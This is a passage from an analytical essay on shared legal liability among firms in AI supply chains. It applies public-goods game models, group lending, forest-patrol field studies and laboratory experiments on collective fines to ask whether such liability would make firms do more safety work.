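The relevant group size for the bill is the number of firms liable for the same harm, which is three in the pharmacy case. Suppose a bill of 10 has a 50 percent chance of arising if any of them is careless, and let r be 2, since at r = 3 a group of three would contribute without any sanction. The critical share is then 0.447. This is easier to reach than the figures for groups of 10 or 20, and most AI products probably involve a similarly small group of liable firms.

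If 100 companies build on the developer's model, a court would not make a travel agency pay for the patient's bleed, so having more customers does not reduce each liable firm's share of the damages. But it can reduce each firm's share of the other benefits of safety work. Chen and colleagues use one N for both the firms that share the pool and the firms that share the fine, but the two groups can differ. If 100 firms share the pool and three share the fine, a firm gets back only 2 percent of what it contributes, and the critical share rises from 0.447 to 0.767. A developer can recover some of that loss through its fees.

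The developer also belongs to many groups. If a flaw in its model could cause a similar accident in each of the 100 products, it would owe a third of each of the 100 bills. One improvement to the model could prevent all of these accidents. The developer would then have a much stronger incentive than a customer who belongs to only one group, as long as the developer could pay.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, would form a single group only if a law made each of them pay for the others' accidents. Neither the EU's product liability rules nor Colorado's law does that. If a law did, the outcome would depend heavily on how the labs made decisions.

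Suppose five labs face the original fine of 2 with a 50 percent chance of inspection. If all five contribute, each earns 2. If one stops, it earns 1.4, which is 2.4 from the pool minus an expected fine of 1. The other four earn only 0.4 each, because they pay for their contributions as well as the fine. A lab that cares only about its own profit would keep contributing, since 2 is more than 1.4. But a lab that mainly wants to beat its rivals would stop, because it would go from level with them to 1 ahead.

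Imitation leads to the same bad result. In a single group, cooperators and defectors get the same share of the pool and pay the same fine, so a defector always earns more than a cooperator by the cost of contributing. If labs copy the most profitable lab, defection spreads however large the fine is. The fine can work in Chen and colleagues' large population because some groups have no defectors and aren't fined, so cooperators can earn more than defectors on average.

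Small populations lie in between. Chen and colleagues found that the critical share of cooperators falls as the population grows. When ten players form random groups of five, a single defector earns more on average (1.40) than the nine cooperators (1.29). Cooperation by 90 percent of players would therefore not be enough, though 80 percent would be enough in a very large population.

### Chosen partners and unequal firms

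Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) note in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* that such models usually assume that groups are random, that players imitate, and that players do not sort themselves by type.

AI firms choose many of their partners and often work with them for years. A firm weighing its own costs would replace x^(N−1) with its estimate of the chance that all its actual partners contribute. In a group of three with r = 2 and an expected bill of 5, it would contribute if that chance exceeded 20 percent. A fine-tuner with two partners it trusts would therefore contribute even if most of the industry were careless. The random-group model is too pessimistic about such a firm, but it may be more accurate for a start-up that must rely on one of a few large developers and cannot inspect any of them.

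Assuming that firms are equal can hide a different problem. Suppose three firms split an expected bill of 5 equally, and safety brings them no other benefit. Safety work costs the developer 2 and each of the others 1. The developer's share of the expected bill is only 1.67, so it does not do the work. The other two then face the bill whatever they do, so they don't do the work either, although the three firms could have prevented expected damages of 5 by spending a total of 4.

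Unequal shares would solve this. If the developer owed half the bill and the other two firms a quarter each, their expected shares would be 2.5, 1.25 and 1.25, each more than that firm's work costs. A court that splits the bill equally could therefore remove everyone's incentive by charging too little to the firm with the most expensive work. This would matter most where only the developer can fix a flaw, because its partners could not make up for its neglect.

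Firms also differ in their power over one another. In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide a population into two classes and let cooperators punish only defectors from the other class. Cooperation can last when both classes punish equally hard. If one class punishes less, defectors take advantage of the weaker enforcement, and cooperation can collapse in the whole population. These are penalties between players, not collective fines, but a supply chain could have a similar weakness. A developer can cut off a careless customer, while a small customer may have no comparable threat.

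Some recent evolutionary models of AI give the players different roles from the start. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers whether to comply with the rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), media coverage can damage the reputation of developers who put profit before safety. It finds that this can make safe development spread, but not if the coverage is unreliable or safety costs too much. Both models sanction developers for their own conduct, so they do not show what a collective fine would do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the incentives and risks in AI development are different enough from those in climate change or nuclear war to need their own models. That is a good reason to treat the exact limits above,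 such as seven firms, as illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Groups that overlap

Large groups can favour cooperation in the public goods game when players have fixed neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, place players on a square grid and vary group size from 5 to 445, in a game without fines. Each player belongs to many overlapping groups and sometimes copies another player who earns more.

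In a randomly mixed population, cooperation survives only if r/N is at least 1. On the grid it can survive at lower values, and the r/N it needs falls as groups grow. Cooperation died out at 0.74 in groups of five and at 0.24 in groups of 301. Szolnoki and Perc describe these values as about equally far from the thresholds for the two group sizes, so the threshold for the large groups must be much lower. The project as a whole still has to be more productive in large groups, since an r/N of 0.24 with 301 members means that the pool multiplies contributions by about 72.

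Cooperators do well on the grid because they form clusters and earn most of their income from one another. The effect is strongest when players earn money with people they would not copy. This may also apply to AI firms, since a pharmacy chain earns money with its developer and fine-tuner but would probably copy other pharmacy chains. Large groups also let defectors recover. When only a few defectors remain, their groups are full of cooperators, so they earn a great deal and can spread again, sometimes taking over completely.

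Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, reach a less favourable result for larger groups. They compare groups of two and three on networks where every player belongs to k groups of the same size. In the standard game, their formulas require r to exceed Nk/(k + 1). If each player belongs to four groups, that threshold is 1.6 for pairs and 2.4 for groups of three, compared with 2 and 3 in a randomly mixed population. Sheng and colleagues emphasise that larger groups therefore need a more productive project. But r/N has to exceed 0.8 in both cases, so group size makes no difference by Szolnoki and Perc's measure. The benefit of very large groups seems to depend on how they overlap on the grid.

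The links between groups can also matter. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) compares groups that share one member with groups connected through a further group interaction. Sharing a member is better for cooperation when there are more groups than members in each group, and connecting through a further interaction is better when there are fewer. A developer that supplies 100 chains of three firms resembles a shared member with more groups than members per group. Real chains also differ in length. According to *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026), mixing games with different numbers of players can create an extra range of conditions in which the outcome, either full cooperation or a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, depends on the starting point.

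### Whom firms copy and what they can see

In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) test what happens when players copy successful groups instead of successful individuals. Such a player favours groups with high average earnings and then imitates a random member. A defector therefore loses the advantage it usually gets from earning more than the cooperators in its own group.

The difference is large in five networks of political collaboration. On average, cooperation wins out once r divided by the average group size exceeds 0.10 if players copy successful groups, 1.21 if they copy successful individuals, and 0.85 if they consider both kinds of success. Wang and colleagues also find that medium-sized groups favor cooperation most, and that when players can change how they learn, cooperators tend to come to copy groups.

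The model has no fines, but copying whole groups should also help a collective fine work, because groups without defectors avoid the fine and do visibly better. A start-up would be copying a group if it adopted the safety practices of a whole successful supply chain. Firms probably find it easier to copy a single profitable competitor, since companies publish their own profits but not their supply chain's. If that competitor made its money by leaving safety work to its partners, the start-up would copy that too.

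Chen and colleagues' players also choose without seeing what the other members of their group have done. In a supply chain, the developer usually acts first, the fine-tuner second and the pharmacy last. Suppose safety work costs each of them 1 and brings no other benefit, and they split an expected bill of 5 equally if any of them skips it. If the pharmacy can see that both partners did their work, it will do its own, because paying 1 is better than paying an expected 1.67. The fine-tuner can foresee this, so it will do its work if the developer has. The developer can foresee both decisions, so it does the work too. This result requires no critical share and doesn't depend on how careless the rest of the industry is. If the pharmacy cannot see the developer's tests, it will do its own work only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that both partners did theirs.

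## The cost of monitoring and punishing partners

The main argument for collective sanctions, made by the law professor Daryl Levinson in 2003, is that the members of a group know more about one another than the state does. *Collective sanctions widely realized* quotes Levinson as saying that group members may be "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals". The threat of a penalty gives them a reason to act. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the members who are punished did anything wrong. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) lists two further arguments, that some people will hesitate to bring a penalty on their colleagues and that members may help the authority find the culprit.

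Employer liability is a familiar example. An American employer owes damages for an employee's fault at work even if it chose, trained and supervised that employee with care. The Becker-Posner Blog (2006) describes this as an efficient kind of collective punishment and notes that the employee usually cannot pay. An employer can also retrain or dismiss a careless employee, but a pharmacy chain has much less power over the developer of its chatbot's language model.

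*Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) found only a few articles that analyse collective liability as a policy tool. Most of these praise mutual monitoring and ignore its costs. A firm has to spend money to find out what its partner did, and more to act on what it learns, while every other firm in the group shares the benefit.

### Borrowers who vouch for one another

*Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) describes the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh as a case where peer monitoring seemed to work. The bank lent to people in groups of about five who guaranteed one another's loans. It made around 475,000 loans a month, averaging $70, and recovered 98 percent of them, compared with 30 to 40 percent for conventional lenders there. Checking a borrower could cost an outside lender more than it would earn on so small a loan, but neighbours already knew who was reliable.

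Suppose that in Varian's model a good borrower turns a loan of 1 into 1.5, a bad borrower turns it into nothing, and an interview costs the bank 1. A single loan can earn at most 0.5, so interviewing a lone applicant isn't worthwhile. If five people apply together, the bank can interview one at random and reject the whole group if that person is a bad risk. Five good loans can earn 2.5, which more than covers one interview. The applicants also have a reason to choose reliable partners.

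A bad borrower can get around this by offering the others a bribe out of the loan. Varian shows that they refuse the largest possible bribe only if V exceeds 2. The bank can lower that threshold by lending to members one at a time and stopping if one fails to repay. If four good borrowers are considering a bad fifth, V then has to exceed only about 1.33.

A careless AI company could offer its developer a high access fee instead of a bribe. The developer would accept if the fee exceeded the liability it expected to take on. Giving a new customer access in stages, with each stage dependent on the last, would work more like Grameen's sequential loans.

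Varian also found that a monitor who lowers the cost of good behaviour by a dollar is worth more than one who raises the cost of bad behaviour by a dollar, because lowering the cost also makes people more willing to take part. By this reasoning, a developer might do more good by giving the pharmacy a ready-made test for drug interactions than by threatening to cut it off.

Even when peer monitoring works, it moves risk from the bank to a cosigner who is less able to bear it, as Stiglitz (1990) points out in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*. A start-up that shares liability with a large developer is in a similar position to the cosigner. Group liability may also do less to prevent default than Grameen's figures suggest. Karlan and Giné (2008), in *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement*, report that a Philippine bank removed group liability from randomly selected groups and saw no increase in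 default after three years.

### When a group resists the authority

Members who can influence one another may use that influence to resist the authority. In work published in 1988 and 1990, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn analysed the choice between compliant control, in which members press one another to obey, and oppositional control, in which they press one another to disobey. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a test of a theory of this kind. The theory's factors include the strength of the sanction, how burdensome it is to obey, and how easily people can push others in either direction. One of its examples of opposition is college students who support one another's drinking.

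The same three firms might enforce a rule or resist it. Suppose their safety work costs 4.5 in total, and they expect to pay damages of H if they skip it. They could also agree to keep no test records, which would cost them 0.9 because faults become harder to trace, but would halve the damages they expect to pay.

If the expected damages, H, are below 1.8, the group's cheapest option is to skip the safety work openly. Between 1.8 and 7.2, its cheapest option is to skip the work and keep no records. The firms gain by pressing one another to do the work only when H is above 7.2. Raising H from 1.5 to 5 would lead them to stop keeping records without making anyone safer. If keeping no records cut the damages by 80 percent instead of half, H would have to exceed 18 before doing the safety work became the cheapest option.

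Rules of evidence can reduce what firms gain by hiding what they know. The EU, for example, presumes a defect when a firm refuses to disclose evidence. The way damages are divided also affects whether firms report their partners. If firms split all damages equally, a pharmacy that reports its fine-tuner's neglect to the authorities may have to pay part of the damages itself. If contribution is based on fault, evidence against the fine-tuner lowers the amount the pharmacy finally pays, so the pharmacy has a reason to produce it.

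Groups can also enforce too much. Heckathorn (1996) describes an "altruist's dilemma", in which the collective good is worth so little that everyone does worse if all contribute than if nobody does. In the public goods game, this happens when the multiplier r is below 1. With five players and an r of 0.8, a contribution of 1 returns 0.16 to each player, so each loses 0.2 if all five contribute. Yet each player still gains 0.16 whenever someone else contributes, and so has a reason to press the others to do so. AI firms might similarly demand certificates from one another because the paperwork helps them in court, even if it prevents almost no harm.

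Rewards can also turn a group against effort. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* models incentives that range from independent rewards to zero-sum competition, and finds conditions in which peer influence and official incentives conflict. Suppose a developer gave a discount only to its safest customer. Any customer that improved its safety would reduce the others' chances of getting the discount, so they might discourage it from improving. A discount for every customer that met a fixed standard would avoid this.

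People in a group often also disagree over how much each should contribute and how to enforce those contributions, as Bakker, Dijkstra and Flache (2016) note in *Compliant and Oppositional Control in Norm Enforcement Institutions*. A developer and a pharmacy could both want a safe chatbot and still dispute which of them should test it for drug interactions.

### Peer punishment in the collective fine model

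In Chen and colleagues' full model, the collective fine can trigger punishment by the players themselves. If an inspection (probability p) leads to the fine d, each cooperator punishes with probability q. A cooperator who punishes takes β from every defector in the group and pays α for each one. Cooperators earn more than defectors when

dp · x^(N−1) + pq(N − 1)[βx − α(1 − x)] > c(1 − r/N).

The first term is still the saving from avoiding the collective fine. The second is what a defector expects to lose to punishers, minus what a cooperator expects to spend on punishing. The right side is still the net cost of contributing.

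The table uses p = q = 0.5, d = 1, α = 0.3, β = 1, r = 3 and c = 1. Its last column tests the model's assumptions and is not one of Chen and colleagues' results.

| Group size | Critical share, collective fine alone | Critical share with peer punishment | Critical share if each punisher has a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.794 | 0.443 | 0.625 |
| 6 | cooperation always dies out | 0.526 | 0.893 |
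| 10 | cooperation always dies out | 0.470 | 0.989 |
| 20 | cooperation always dies out | 0.368 | cooperation always dies out |

With peer punishment, the critical share rises until groups reach six players, then falls. Large groups do well because each defector faces more punishers. If half the population cooperates, a defector faces an average of 0.75 punishers after an inspection in a group of four and 4.75 in a group of 20. Punishers in the larger group also have more defectors to punish, but each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by only 0.3 and the defector's by 1.

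This advantage depends on every punisher being able to punish each of 19 players as hard as each of three. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, assume that a punisher has a fixed amount of time and energy, so more targets means less punishment for each. Dividing both α and β by N − 1 applies that idea to Chen and colleagues' model. Punishment can then take at most 1 from a defector after an inspection, however large the group. The critical share rises with group size, and in groups of 12 or more, cooperation dies out whatever its initial level.

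A fixed budget seems more realistic for companies. A compliance team that can examine three partners thoroughly cannot examine 19 as thoroughly without more staff. A developer can automate some checks on its customers, so its budget may cover more partners than a pharmacy's. But the developer would probably still need people to read contracts and investigate unusual cases.

The model also leaves out the cost of finding the defector. It assumes that every punisher knows whom to punish once an inspection succeeds, and α covers only the punishment. In an AI supply chain, finding out which firm was careless may be the most expensive part of enforcement.

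### Second-order free-riding

A cooperator who never punishes still benefits when others deter defectors. Leaving monitoring and punishment to others is called second-order free-riding. In Chen and colleagues' equations, a cooperator who punishes earns pα(N − 1)(1 − x) less than one who doesn't. In a group of 20 with cooperation at 50 percent, the difference is 1.425, which is more than the contribution itself. Their model keeps q fixed, so players cannot learn to stop punishing. If they could, q would tend to fall.

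Henrich and Boyd (2001) report a related result by Boyd and Richerson from 1992. If punishers personally gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment may spread at first, but only to a modest frequency. Penalties for people who fail to punish, which Boyd and Richerson also considered, can sustain cooperation in large groups, but they can sustain a useless custom just as well.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) are more optimistic, arguing in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation. Chen and colleagues' formula gives this view some support. In a group of 20, universal cooperation remains stable if each cooperator has at least a 4 percent chance of punishing. With fixed budgets, however, that chance must exceed 70 percent.

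Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) point out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* that when everybody contributes, nobody needs punishing, so observers can't tell a punisher from a cooperator who would never punish. Cooperators who won't punish can then become common by chance, after which defectors can return with little risk of punishment.

They compare this kind of peer punishment with a fund that players pay into before the game starts, much as people pay for a police force. In their version of the public goods game, each contribution is tripled and shared among the other players, so five players who all contribute 1 earn 2 each. Paying into the fund costs each player another 0.7, which leaves 1.3. Each player who pays adds 0.7 to the fine on every free-rider. With four payers, someone who skips both payments saves 1.7 but is fined 2.8.

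In the simplest version, a player who contributes to the project but not to the punishment fund saves 0.7 and pays no fine. In the long run, only one-seventh of the players then support the fund. If the fund also fines those who don't pay into it, such a player loses 2.8 to save 0.7, and almost all players end up supporting the fund. Those who haven't paid are easy to identify because payments are due before the game begins.

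Without a punishment fund, peer punishers make up about 94 percent of a population of 100, whether or not they also punish people who contribute but don't punish others. They each earn a payoff of 2 when everyone contributes. When peer punishment and the fund compete, the fund prevails only if it fines people who refuse to pay for it, even though its supporters earn less than peer punishers would. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

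Both methods work only if players can stay out of the joint project and earn a modest income elsewhere, which the simulations set at 1. When participation is compulsory, defectors take over. AI firms can usually refuse a deal, so the voluntary version seems closer to their situation. However, a start-up built around one developer's model may have no good alternative.

Firms in a supply chain could copy the fund by paying for an independent audit before launch. If one refused to pay, the others would know before signing and could exclude it.

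### Careless firms that punish

Defectors, who contribute nothing, can also punish those who contribute. Powers and colleagues modelled these antisocial punishers and found that they can prevent cooperation from evolving under a range of group sizes and rates of movement between groups. Researchers had previously argued informally that dividing a population into groups would instead favour cooperators who punish.

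In their model, a player gives up 0.1 to contribute and up to 0.1 to punish, and loses up to 0.5 when punished, depending on the proportion of punishers. In a very large group, cooperators who punish do better than ordinary defectors once they make up more than a third of the group. To do better than antisocial punishers, they have to make up more than 58 percent. In groups of fewer than nine, a contributor gets back more than it gives even without punishment, so small groups are less vulnerable.

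Similarly, a large customer could threaten to leave an AI developer that insisted on safety tests. A fine-tuner that reported a flaw in the base model might lose a discount. These threats would discourage firms from being careful, and a firm might make them just to avoid the cost of testing, without wanting to cause harm.

A firm may also police its partners while neglecting its own work. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) simulate punishers who cooperate and punishers who defect, on a grid where each player interacts with its neighbours. Without the grid, cooperators who don't punish crowd out those who do. On the grid, these two types of cooperator separate into clusters, and the punishing cooperators can then drive back defectors while the others lose to defectors. When punishing costs 0.1, a fine of about 0.33 is enough to eliminate defectors.

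When the punishers are themselves defectors, a moderate fine helps cooperation, but a very large one does not. These punishers fine one another as well as ordinary defectors, so a large enough fine eliminates them, and cooperation returns to the level it would have without punishment. A developer that tests its own models poorly but polices its customers could therefore still do some good, as long as the penalties didn't drive such developers out of the market.

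### What a firm gains by auditing its partner

Shared liability gives a firm a financial reason to monitor its partner only if the partner's carelessness would cost the firm money. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the fine-tuner has skipped safety work costing 1, and that if it has, expected damages are 5. An audit costs 0.4 and is certain to find the problem in time to fix it. The developer and the pharmacy are careful but still liable to the patient. The audit is worth doing because it prevents expected damages of 1 at an expected cost of 0.6, including the safety work.

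| How the firms divide the damages | Pharmacy's expected saving from the audit | Would it pay 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
| By fault, and the fine-tuner can pay | 0 | No |
| Equally among all three | 0.33 | No |
| Equally between developer and pharmacy, because the fine-tuner has no money | 0.50 | Yes |
| Pharmacy pays everything | 1.00 | Yes |

When contribution works perfectly, the pharmacy has no financial reason to audit. The fine-tuner has the full incentive to do its own safety work, so there is less need for an audit. When the fine-tuner has no money, an audit would save the pharmacy and the developer 0.50 each. The pharmacy would audit if it were the only firm that could, but each firm would rather let the other pay. If they agree in advance to split the cost, each pays 0.20 and comes out 0.30 ahead.

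Auditing can also be legally risky. A pharmacy that finds a flaw and keeps the chatbot running may look more negligent than one that never checked. The law can reduce this risk by treating a reasonable check as part of due care. The misuse defence in Colorado's abandoned 2025 clause would have similarly rewarded developers for checking on their customers.

### What partners can check and enforce

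Firms can test some things about a partner's system without seeing inside it. Li and colleagues used only questions and graded answers to show that one medical version of Llama was far less safe than another. A pharmacy could run a similar test before choosing a supplier, and would need very few questions to notice a difference that large.

Rare errors are much more expensive to find. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, the pharmacy needs about 3,000 test questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 100 hours to check them. The pharmacy might have to repeat the work whenever the developer or fine-tuner updated the model. If 100 pharmacies used the same chatbot, a shared test could save most of them this expense, though each would still have to test its own system prompt.

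Trade secrets make it harder to find the cause of an error. The developer may refuse to disclose its training data, and the fine-tuner may refuse to show the medical texts it used. The firms also can't see one another's system prompts. An independent auditor could examine all of this in confidence and tell the partners which firm has to fix the problem. The developer's contract with the fine-tuner and the fine-tuner's contract with the pharmacy would both need to give the auditor access, because the pharmacy may have no contract with the developer.

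A developer that runs its model on its own servers has more ways to supervise customers. It can look for signs of forbidden uses, limit what customers may do, and cut off those that break its terms of use. But it may be unable to tell whether the pharmacy has stopped its pharmacist's reviews, because they happen outside the developer's system. A contract could require the pharmacy to keep records of those reviews.

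Cutting off a customer also costs the developer its fees. Suppose a careless customer adds 1.67 a year to the developer's expected liability but brings in 3 a year in profit. Dropping that customer would leave the developer 1.33 a year worse off, so the threat to do so isn't credible, and the customer probably knows it. If the customer brought in only 1, the developer would gain by ending the contract. Terms of use may therefore restrain small customers more than large ones. A threat to suspend the large customer for a month is more credible, because it would cost the developer only 0.25 in lost profit.

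Deployers' threats against developers are often weaker. If the pharmacy leaves its developer, it has to find another model and test the chatbot again, while the developer loses one customer among many. This imbalance matters in Chen and colleagues' formula. In the earlier chain of three firms with r = 2 and a shared bill of 10, the critical share was 0.447 without peer punishment. If punishing a partner costs 0.3 and takes 1 from the partner, with q still at 0.5, the critical share falls to 0.378. If punishing costs 0.9, the critical share rises to 0.457, because careful firms lose too much by punishing. In this example, punishment helps only if it costs the punisher less than about 81 percent of what it costs the careless firm.

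A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, gives up most of its power to enforce its terms. It cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and it may never learn who is using them. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but the developer would have to discover a breach and sue. Most of the monitoring therefore falls to the deployer, which can still test the finished product and refuse to buy it, but knows less than the developer about how the model was trained.

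## Experiments and field studies of groups punished together

Chen and colleagues give the Wolong nature reserve in Sichuan, China, as an example of collective fines. In 2001 its administrators began paying local households to guard the forest against illegal logging, and households that guarded the same parcel shared the penalty if loggers got in. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, compared groups of different sizes under this scheme. Every group faced the penalty, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the penalty itself.

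### Forest patrols in Wolong

The administrators first planned to give each household its own parcel, but managing so many boundaries would have cost too much. Instead, they drew the boundaries along rivers, ridges and valleys, and assigned each parcel to a group of one to 16 households. Households could choose neither their parcel nor their partners. Each group decided how often to patrol and whether to take turns. Some groups punished members who missed patrols, for example by cutting their payments or reprimanding them.

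The administrators also checked the parcels themselves. If they found illegal logging, every household in the group lost the same amount from its annual payment, which was at most about 1,000 yuan, or 20 days' wages for local labour. Households lost nothing if they reported the loggers, and the administrators punished the loggers instead.

Yang and colleagues surveyed 156 households about their patrols in 2007. The time each household spent rose with group size, peaked at 9.2 working days a year in groups of eight or nine households, and fell in larger groups. The estimate controls for each household's size, number of workers, education, income, dependence on farming, distance from the main road and ties to local leaders. Households with such ties patrolled 54 percent less than others, probably because their reputation kept loggers away, so patrol time is an imperfect measure of how well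 a group protected its forest.

Satellite images of 151 parcels give a more direct measure. Between 2001 and 2007, forest cover grew most where nine households shared a parcel, by 15.8 percentage points. The fitted curve puts the gain at about 9 points for a single household, 12 for a group of three and 11 for a group of 16. This estimate controls for slope, wetness, altitude, parcel size, remoteness, forest cover in 2001 and the tendency of neighbouring parcels to change together.

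The best group size is the same on both measures, and the forest result holds without the single-household parcels or the two parcels with 15 and 16 households. But the administrators did not form the groups at random. Larger groups got bigger and more distant parcels, and the survey counted travel as patrol time, which could have moved the peak in patrol time toward larger groups. Yang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that distance did not explain the curve. They also excluded one parcel that had done far worse than their model predicted. They had a good reason, since tourism development was changing the land there, but nine households guarded that parcel, so including it would probably have lowered the estimated best group size.

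They explain the peak by arguing that larger groups contain more free-riders but also punish them more. They estimate that each additional household raised the probability of free-riding by 15 percent and strengthened enforcement within the group by 10 percent, while a change from weak to strong enforcement reduced free-riding by 52 percent. Multiplying the last two figures gives a reduction of about 5 percent per additional household, which offsets only about a third of the increase, so free-riding would still rise with group size. Something else must have helped groups of nine do better than groups of three, most likely that very small groups had too few people to patrol properly.

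An example shows how this could produce a peak. Suppose a patrol needs at least three people, and the chance that a household sends someone falls by 5 percentage points with each household in the group. In a group of three, each household turns up 85 percent of the time, and the patrol goes ahead 61 percent of the time. In a group of nine, each household turns up 55 percent of the time, but the patrol goes ahead 95 percent of the time. In a group of 16, each household turns up 20 percent of the time, and the patrol goes ahead 65 percent of the time.

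Wolong's households had several advantages over firms in an AI supply chain. They lived near the forest and could hear trees falling. Stolen timber had almost no way out except the main road, which had a checkpoint at each end. Any household could also do another's patrol, whereas a pharmacy can't run an AI developer's safety tests. A group size of nine is therefore not a useful guide for AI law. The exemption for households that reported loggers is more relevant, because it gave neighbours a reason to produce evidence, as contribution by fault does for firms.

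### The dispute over medium-sized groups

In Chen and colleagues' full model, where an inspection can also lead members to punish one another, medium-sized groups do worst. At the settings used earlier for peer punishment, cooperation spreads only if cooperators make up at least 53 percent of the population in groups of six, 49 percent in groups of nine and 40 percent in groups of 16. Groups of 16 should therefore do better than groups of nine, but in Wolong they did worse.

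Chen and colleagues reply that the range of group sizes in Wolong was small, so the field data could not have captured both opposing effects in their model. This reply is not very convincing, because the worst group size at their settings, six, is well inside Wolong's range. If cooperation falls and then rises as groups grow, a narrow range might contain only the fall or only the rise, but not a peak. Yang and colleagues had also anticipated the objection, accepting that the range might look small but pointing out that it was wide enough for a curve to appear.

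The model seems more likely to describe a different situation from Wolong's. In the model, an authority fines a group after catching a member who did not contribute. In Wolong, the penalty depended on whether anyone had logged the parcel, so a household could skip its patrols without triggering a penalty if the others patrolled enough. Giving each punisher a fixed budget doesn't resolve the mismatch, because larger groups then do worse at every size, while in Wolong they did worse only above nine households. Neither version of the model accounts for the benefit of having more people to send on patrol in a larger group.

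A chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, argues that larger groups may also be more successful than smaller ones among the van panchayats, or forest councils, of Kumaon in the Indian Himalaya. Its argument does not depend on a collective fine. Yang and colleagues cite the chapter and a 2001 article by Agrawal and Goyal for the point that small groups often lack the labour, time and money that large ones can use. But they criticise both for plotting collective action against group size without accounting for other differences, so the Himalayan evidence is weaker than the evidence from Wolong.

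Safety tests can have the same economics as forest patrols because many pharmacies can use the same test. But firms can share the cost of monitoring without sharing liability.

### Fines on a whole group in the laboratory

Dickson's unpublished 2007 paper described itself as apparently the first laboratory experiment on collective punishment. According to Chapkovski, participants played a public goods game in groups of five, and one randomly chosen member of each group could punish the others only collectively. When the punisher earned more if the others contributed more, collective punishment raised contributions slightly and briefly. When the punisher's interests were opposed to the group's, it lowered contributions. This is a reason not to let a regulator keep the fines it collects, since it would then gain from violations.

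In Chapkovski's experiment, 108 people played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three. Each round, a player received 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned half a token to each of the three members. A computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the group's contributions. In some groups, a player caught giving 10 tokens or fewer lost 7. In others, all three members lost 7 if the computer caught any of them giving that little. In some groups, members could also punish one another, spending 1 token for every 2 they took away.

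| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Members could not punish one another | Members could punish one another |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the individual | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| Fine on the whole group | 8.1 | 10.0 |

Group fines did no better than individual ones. When members could punish one another, they gave less under the group fine, the opposite of what Levinson's argument for collective sanctions implies. Chapkovski reports this difference as statistically significant, but the test appears to count each of a player's 15 choices as separate evidence. A regression that accounts for repeated choices by the same person puts the overall gap between group and individual fines at 0.7 tokens, with a standard error of 1.2, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

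The fine was also too small to change a selfish player's behaviour. A player who gave 11 tokens instead of none lost 5.5 and avoided an expected fine of at most 2.3. The fine would have had to exceed 16.5 tokens to make compliance worthwhile, and under the group fine even that would have been enough only for a player who was sure both partners would comply. No group played without a fine, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group fine is better than no fine. It also provides little evidence about the effect of damages large enough to make safety work worthwhile.

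The computer could identify the free-rider at no cost. This removed the main advantage claimed for collective sanctions, which is that group members know more than the authority. A court that could tell which firm had neglected its tests would have little reason to make the others pay, except to compensate the victim if that firm was insolvent.

Some of the players' behaviour may carry over to firms. In 28 percent of their choices, players gave exactly 11 tokens, the least they could give without risking a fine. A firm might similarly do only what a safety standard requires. After getting caught, players tended to comply for a while under the group fine, but gave less in the next round under the individual fine.

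A large majority of players considered the group fine unfair, and players who thought their rule was fairer contributed more. Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* gives the familiar example of a football governing body that bans all of a team's supporters from the next match after a few of them light flares. Joint and several liability spares firms that are not themselves liable, but a developer that is 1 percent at fault and has to pay most of the damages because its partner is bankrupt might feel much like a banned supporter. If its managers conclude that being careful won't protect them, they may take less care.

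### Penalties that a group accepts in advance

*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023) found a group penalty that worked. Participants played in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds. In each round, a member either contributed 20 tokens, which returned 10 to every member, or contributed nothing. Everyone learned the group's exact total, but reports of each other member's choice were wrong 40 percent of the time. Firms in an AI supply chain are in a similar position if they can test the finished chatbot but can barely see one another's work.

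Members of some groups decided whether to punish after seeing the results, while members of others committed beforehand to a penalty that followed automatically. For group penalties, the experimenters picked one member's decision at random and applied it to everyone. A group penalty took 20 tokens from each member. When members had committed to it beforehand, it applied if even one of them contributed nothing.

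| Penalty | When members decided on it | Share who contributed in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34% |
| On individuals | After seeing the results | 29% |
| On individuals | Beforehand | 50% |
| On the whole group | After seeing the results | 30% |
| On the whole group | Beforehand | 62–66% |

Unlike Chapkovski's fine, this penalty was large enough to matter. Contributing cost a member a net 10 tokens and could save them 20, so it was worthwhile if they saw at least a 50 percent chance that all three others would contribute. A penalty of the same size had no effect when members decided whether to impose it afterwards, because doing so cost them money and could not change what had happened. Individual penalties also worked better when members committed to them in advance, and Duell and colleagues describe the further advantage of the group penalty as weak.

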